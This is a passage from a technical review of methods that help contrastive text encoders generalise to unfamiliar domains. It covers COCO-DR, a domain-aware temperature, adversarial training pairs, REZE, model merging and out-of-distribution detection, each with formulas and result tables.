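COCO-DR uses different methods for unfamiliar documents and unfamiliar queries. For documents, it continues self-supervised contrastive training on the BEIR collections, using two non-overlapping passages from the same document as each positive pair. It also continues training the model to predict missing words. This is a form of domain adaptation because the encoder trains on documents from the new datasets, though Yu and colleagues call the method zero-shot because it uses no queries or relevance labels from those datasets.

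The remedy for unfamiliar queries applies later, during fine-tuning on MS MARCO. The program sorts the training queries into 50 groups by their embeddings and minimizes

L = Σᵢ αᵢ · ωᵢ · ℓᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to ℓᵢ^0.25

where ℓᵢ is the retrieval loss for group i. The weight αᵢ favours hard groups, so a group with 16 times the loss of another gets twice the α. The weight ωᵢ is larger if a training step that helps group i would also help the other groups. The program estimates this from the dot products of the groups' gradients.

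This reweighting requires no information about the new queries, but it relies on rare kinds of query in MS MARCO resembling common ones elsewhere. For example, MS MARCO has a query about how long hepatitis C survives outside the body, and the COVID dataset has a similar one about the coronavirus. Reweighting raised nDCG@10 by almost six points on both.

The table gives average nDCG@10 on 18 BEIR datasets for two model sizes.

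| Version | 110 million parameters | 335 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full COCO-DR | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| Without reweighting | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| Without training on BEIR documents | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Without either | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Without any contrastive pretraining or reweighting | 41.8 | 44.5 |

Removing the BEIR documents lowered scores by 1.5 and 2.1 points, and removing the reweighting lowered them by 0.5 and 0.6. The version without BEIR documents still had contrastive pretraining on MS MARCO passages, so its lower score comes from the missing text rather than a missing contrastive loss. Some of the benefit of that text may come from word prediction, which was a strong adaptation method in the tests by Wang, Reimers and Gurevych.

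For the smaller model, about two thirds of the total gain from the BEIR documents came from two datasets, biomedical questions (up 7.6 points) and scientific claims (up 9.4). Scores fell on six of the 18 datasets, including news search and Touché. Training on the target documents therefore seems most useful when their vocabulary is specialised.

### A temperature that depends on the domain

Sometimes a developer has no text from the new domain but knows which source each training text came from. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) use these source labels to give more weight to negatives from the anchor's own domain. The encoder then needs features other than domain to distinguish the anchor from those negatives, as with same-topic negatives in style training.

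During training, a small classifier predicts each item's domain from its current embedding. From its predictions, the program calculates wᵢⱼ, the probability that anchor i and negative j come from the same domain, and sets a separate temperature for each negative:

τᵢⱼ = max( τ_α + τ_β · (1/N − wᵢⱼ), τ_min )

Here N is the number of domains, τ_α is the ordinary temperature, τ_β sets the strength of the adjustment, and τ_min is a lower limit. Suppose there are two domains and both τ_α and τ_β are 0.1. A negative that probably shares the anchor's domain (w = 0.9) gets a temperature of 0.06, and one that probably doesn't (w = 0.1) gets 0.14. If both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the anchor, the first contributes about 300 times as much to the sum in the loss. The effect reverses when the cosine similarity is clearly below zero, but those examples contribute little to the sum. As the embeddings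 lose information about the domain, w approaches 1/N and the temperature returns to τ_α.

Lewis and colleagues tested this rule on images, not text. They coloured handwritten 3s and 5s from the MNIST dataset in shades around red for one training domain and around blue for the other, then tested on green digits. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on 69 labelled digits, and how often a classifier could tell the two training domains apart, where guessing gives 50%.

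| Training | New colour | Familiar colours | Domain identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 78.4% | 88.0% | 68.8% |
| Negatives from the anchor's domain only | 72.8% | 89.6% | 49.6% |
| Ordinary loss with an MMD penalty | 68.8% | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Domain-aware temperature | 81.9% | 94.5% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary loss with random colour changes | 97.8% | 97.6% | 49.0% |

The domain-aware temperature improved accuracy by 3.5 points on the new colour and 6.5 on familiar ones. Two other methods also made the domain harder to identify but did worse than the ordinary loss on green digits, so hiding the domain isn't enough by itself. Changing colours at random within the positive pairs worked far better than any of these methods. But this requires knowing in advance what will change, and few features of text can be changed as cleanly as colour. On text, the domain-aware temperature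 might discard useful information about subjects such as medicine.

### Adversarial pairs

Small changes in wording can also make a text unfamiliar, especially if someone chooses them to fool a classifier. Rafiei Asl, Panzade and colleagues (2024), in *RobustSentEmbed*, prepare an encoder for this by adding the most harmful small disturbance they can find to its training pairs. They start with SimCSE's dropout pairs and look for

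δ* = argmax L(X + δ, X⁺), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where X and X⁺ are the two numerical versions of a sentence, L is the contrastive loss and ε limits the size of the disturbance δ. The program takes five small steps in directions that raise the loss, and shrinks δ whenever it exceeds the limit. The disturbed version then becomes an extra positive. Another part of the loss trains a second network to recognise replaced words with the help of the sentence's embedding, which encourages the embedding to record details of the wording.

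The method needs no information about the new data. Rafiei Asl and colleagues compared it with SimCSE, using BERT as the base for both. The table shows how often attacks that altered the wording caused the model to make an error, where lower is better, and scores on ordinary tasks, where higher is better.

| Test | SimCSE | RobustSentEmbed |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler attack, seven classification and inference tasks | 72.6% | 37.1% |
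| BERTAttack, the same seven tasks | 75.5% | 38.8% |
| BERTAttack, two similarity tasks | 32.2% | 12.8% |
| Ordinary similarity, average correlation | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| Ordinary classification, average accuracy | 85.7% | 86.0% |

Both attacks replace important words with others of similar meaning. The disturbances in training alter numbers inside the network rather than words, so the protection carried over to a kind of change that the pairs didn't contain. More than a third of the attacks on the classification and inference tasks still succeeded.

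The gains on ordinary tasks are less certain. The team chose the final checkpoint by its average similarity score, and the best settings in its tuning experiments scored 77.90, the same as the final average on the seven similarity datasets. This suggests that the test scores guided the choice of settings. None of the experiments measures transfer to a new subject, so they are evidence only of robustness to word swaps.

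### Limiting the damage from specialist training

Training on a specialist domain can make an encoder worse if the datasets are small and have little in common. In *REZE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in finance, programming and chemistry. For each domain, they trained encoders on a mixture of classification, search and similarity data that excluded the target dataset, then fine-tuned them on a few labelled examples from the target dataset. The pairs in the mixture come from labelled datasets, so training on it is not self-supervised.

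REZE adds a penalty to InfoNCE that limits how far the embeddings move. Before training, the program joins the original embeddings of each anchor and its positive into one long vector and finds the main directions in which these vectors vary. If the datasets' averages differ greatly along a direction, REZE treats the difference as a quirk of the tasks and pulls the outlying averages towards the median. Suppose five datasets have averages of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 along one direction. The average distance from the median is 1, so REZE moves the outlier towards 1, and at a strength of 0.7 it ends up at 2.2. The penalty is

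1 − cos(r, r̂)

where r is the pair's current joined vector and r̂ is its corrected original.

The table shows average scores after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

| Encoder and domain | Fine-tuning only | Ordinary domain training first | REZE first |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, finance | 72.0 | 62.7 | 77.2 |
| E5, programming | 39.1 | 32.0 | 50.0 |
| E5, chemistry | 80.4 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion), finance | 57.0 | 55.5 | 74.9 |
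| Qwen3 (0.6 billion), programming | 40.2 | 12.1 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion), chemistry | 75.4 | 64.8 | 76.2 |

Ordinary domain training lowered every score in the table, while REZE usually raised them. REZE's advantage shrinks as labelled data grow. For E5 in finance, its lead over fine-tuning alone fell from 5.2 points to 1.0 with 1,000 labelled examples. With another encoder, GTE, REZE did slightly worse than ordinary domain training on chemistry.

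Lee and colleagues used batches of only eight pairs, which gave each anchor few negatives and may have made ordinary training perform worse than it would with larger batches. REZE's penalty also both corrects differences between datasets and keeps the encoder close to its original state, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. The second could explain much of the gain by itself. A more even spread of embeddings probably doesn't explain the gain. REZE did spread them more evenly than ordinary domain training, but whitening, which forces an even spread after training, cut E5's chemistry score from 76.7 to 43.8.

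These scores measure adaptation with labelled examples from the target task, so they are weak evidence of how well an encoder would perform in a domain it was not trained on.

### Merging models trained on different samples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, change the finished weights instead of the loss. They train several copies of the same pretrained model with InfoNCE, each on its own random sample from about two million training examples, mostly labelled. They then merge the copies by averaging the directions and lengths of their weight vectors. The merged encoder takes no more compute to run than any one of the copies, and making it requires no knowledge of the new data.

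The idea comes from bagging, an older technique that averages the predictions of models trained on different samples so that their errors partly cancel. The table shows results for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Cost is relative to training one model on all the data.

| Training | Cost | Familiar MTEB tasks | New MTEB tasks | Specialist search | Code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
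| One model on all the data | 1.0 | 73.1 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 56.1 |
| Two models on half the data each, merged | 1.0 | 73.3 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Five models on 20% to 100% of the data, merged | 3.0 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 53.2 | 61.1 |

The two merged halves are the fairest comparison because they cost no more to train than the single model. They gained only 0.2 points on familiar tasks but 1.5 to 5.9 on new ones. (Elsewhere in the paper, the scores on new MTEB tasks are slightly higher, at 57.3, 58.6 and 59.1.)

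The benefit was much smaller for a model with four billion parameters. Merging two halves barely changed its score on new MTEB tasks (60.5 against 60.6), and added 0.8 points on specialist search and 1.4 on code search. The larger model may have less to gain, but Zhang and colleagues also trained it differently, updating only a small set of added weights.

Part of the gain may come from shorter training rather than from averaging. Each half-trained copy takes fewer steps away from the pretrained model, and in the same paper, models trained on as little as 20% of the data sometimes did better on new tasks than a model trained on all of it.

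Merging copies of a model works only if each copy was trained on varied data. For the larger model, merging one copy per type of task gave an average score of 65.7 on the English MTEB, while merging one copy per dataset gave 47.1. A single model trained on all the data scored 69.1.

Merging can also reduce the training needed to update an encoder. When the team added multilingual and programming data, they trained a new copy on these and 40% of the old data, then merged it with the existing encoder. For the smaller model, the merged encoder scored 54.9 on specialist search, compared with 52.5 for one retrained on all the data. For the larger model, the two approaches scored about the same.

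### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

If an encoder doesn't work well under a shift, a system can still try to detect unfamiliar texts, which is called out-of-distribution detection, and pass them to a person. This partly conflicts with the aim of the other methods, because if an encoder removed all information about the domain, a detector using its output couldn't identify texts from a new one.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on labelled data with an ordinary classification loss plus a supervised contrastive loss. They tried a standard softmax loss, similar to InfoNCE, and a margin loss that penalises

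- the squared distance between two texts of the same class
- any shortfall when the squared distance between texts of different classes is below a margin ξ

The program sets ξ to the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch. To decide whether a new text is familiar, the detector measures its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average. This distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the embeddings normally vary a lot.

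The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. The unfamiliar texts came from datasets for other tasks.

| Detection score | Classification loss only | With softmax contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest class probability | 35.0% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7.3% | 10.5% | 1.7% |

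The margin loss helped, but the standard contrastive loss made detection worse. Zhou and colleagues point out that the softmax loss hardly changes the encoder once positives score well above negatives, whereas the margin loss keeps separating the classes. The choice of detection score mattered even more than the choice of loss. Accuracy on the original classification tasks stayed almost the same.

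*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) found that RoBERTa detected most new domains almost perfectly without fine-tuning. The detector measures the distance from a new text to one of its nearest neighbours among the familiar texts. The table again shows the share of unfamiliar texts wrongly accepted.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | No fine-tuning | Classification loss | With supervised contrastive loss |
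|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from an inference dataset | 0.0% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 21.0% | 74.1% | 82.4% |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 84.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The two findings are compatible because the papers make different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues showed that a margin loss improves detection in a model that is being fine-tuned anyway. Uppaal and colleagues showed that, for a new domain, using the model without fine-tuning can work even better.

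Fine-tuning makes a new class from the same domain easier to detect and text from another domain harder to detect, because it moves the embeddings of different classes apart. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa places all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, with the averages of different classes only about 1.5 degrees apart. Text from another domain falls outside the cluster and is easy to detect, but a new class from the same domain falls inside it. Fine-tuning moves the class averages about 90 degrees apart, which makes the new class easier to separate, but text from another domain can then land between the classes.

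New classes are still difficult. When Zhou and colleagues held out one class from a dataset, the margin loss raised AUROC only from 75.5 to 76.6 on questions and from 77.2 to 78.5 on newsgroup posts. In the 2023 results for news topics, every measure is identical with and without the supervised contrastive loss.

Near-perfect detection of a new domain can also have limited practical value. Newsgroup posts differ from the comparison texts in format and often in length, which may make them easy to tell apart. A detector can also reject texts that the classifier would handle well. Uppaal and colleagues count short film reviews as unfamiliar, but Zhou and colleagues deliberately don't, because long and short reviews have the same two labels, positive and negative.

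A model that hasn't been fine-tuned can't classify the texts it accepts, and training only a classifier on top of it reached 61% accuracy in one test, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. In one of their tests, AUROC for detecting a new domain was 95.5 after one pass through the training data and 91.9 after ten. A developer with enough compute to encode each text twice could instead use the original model to detect texts from new domains and the fine-tuned one to classify the rest.
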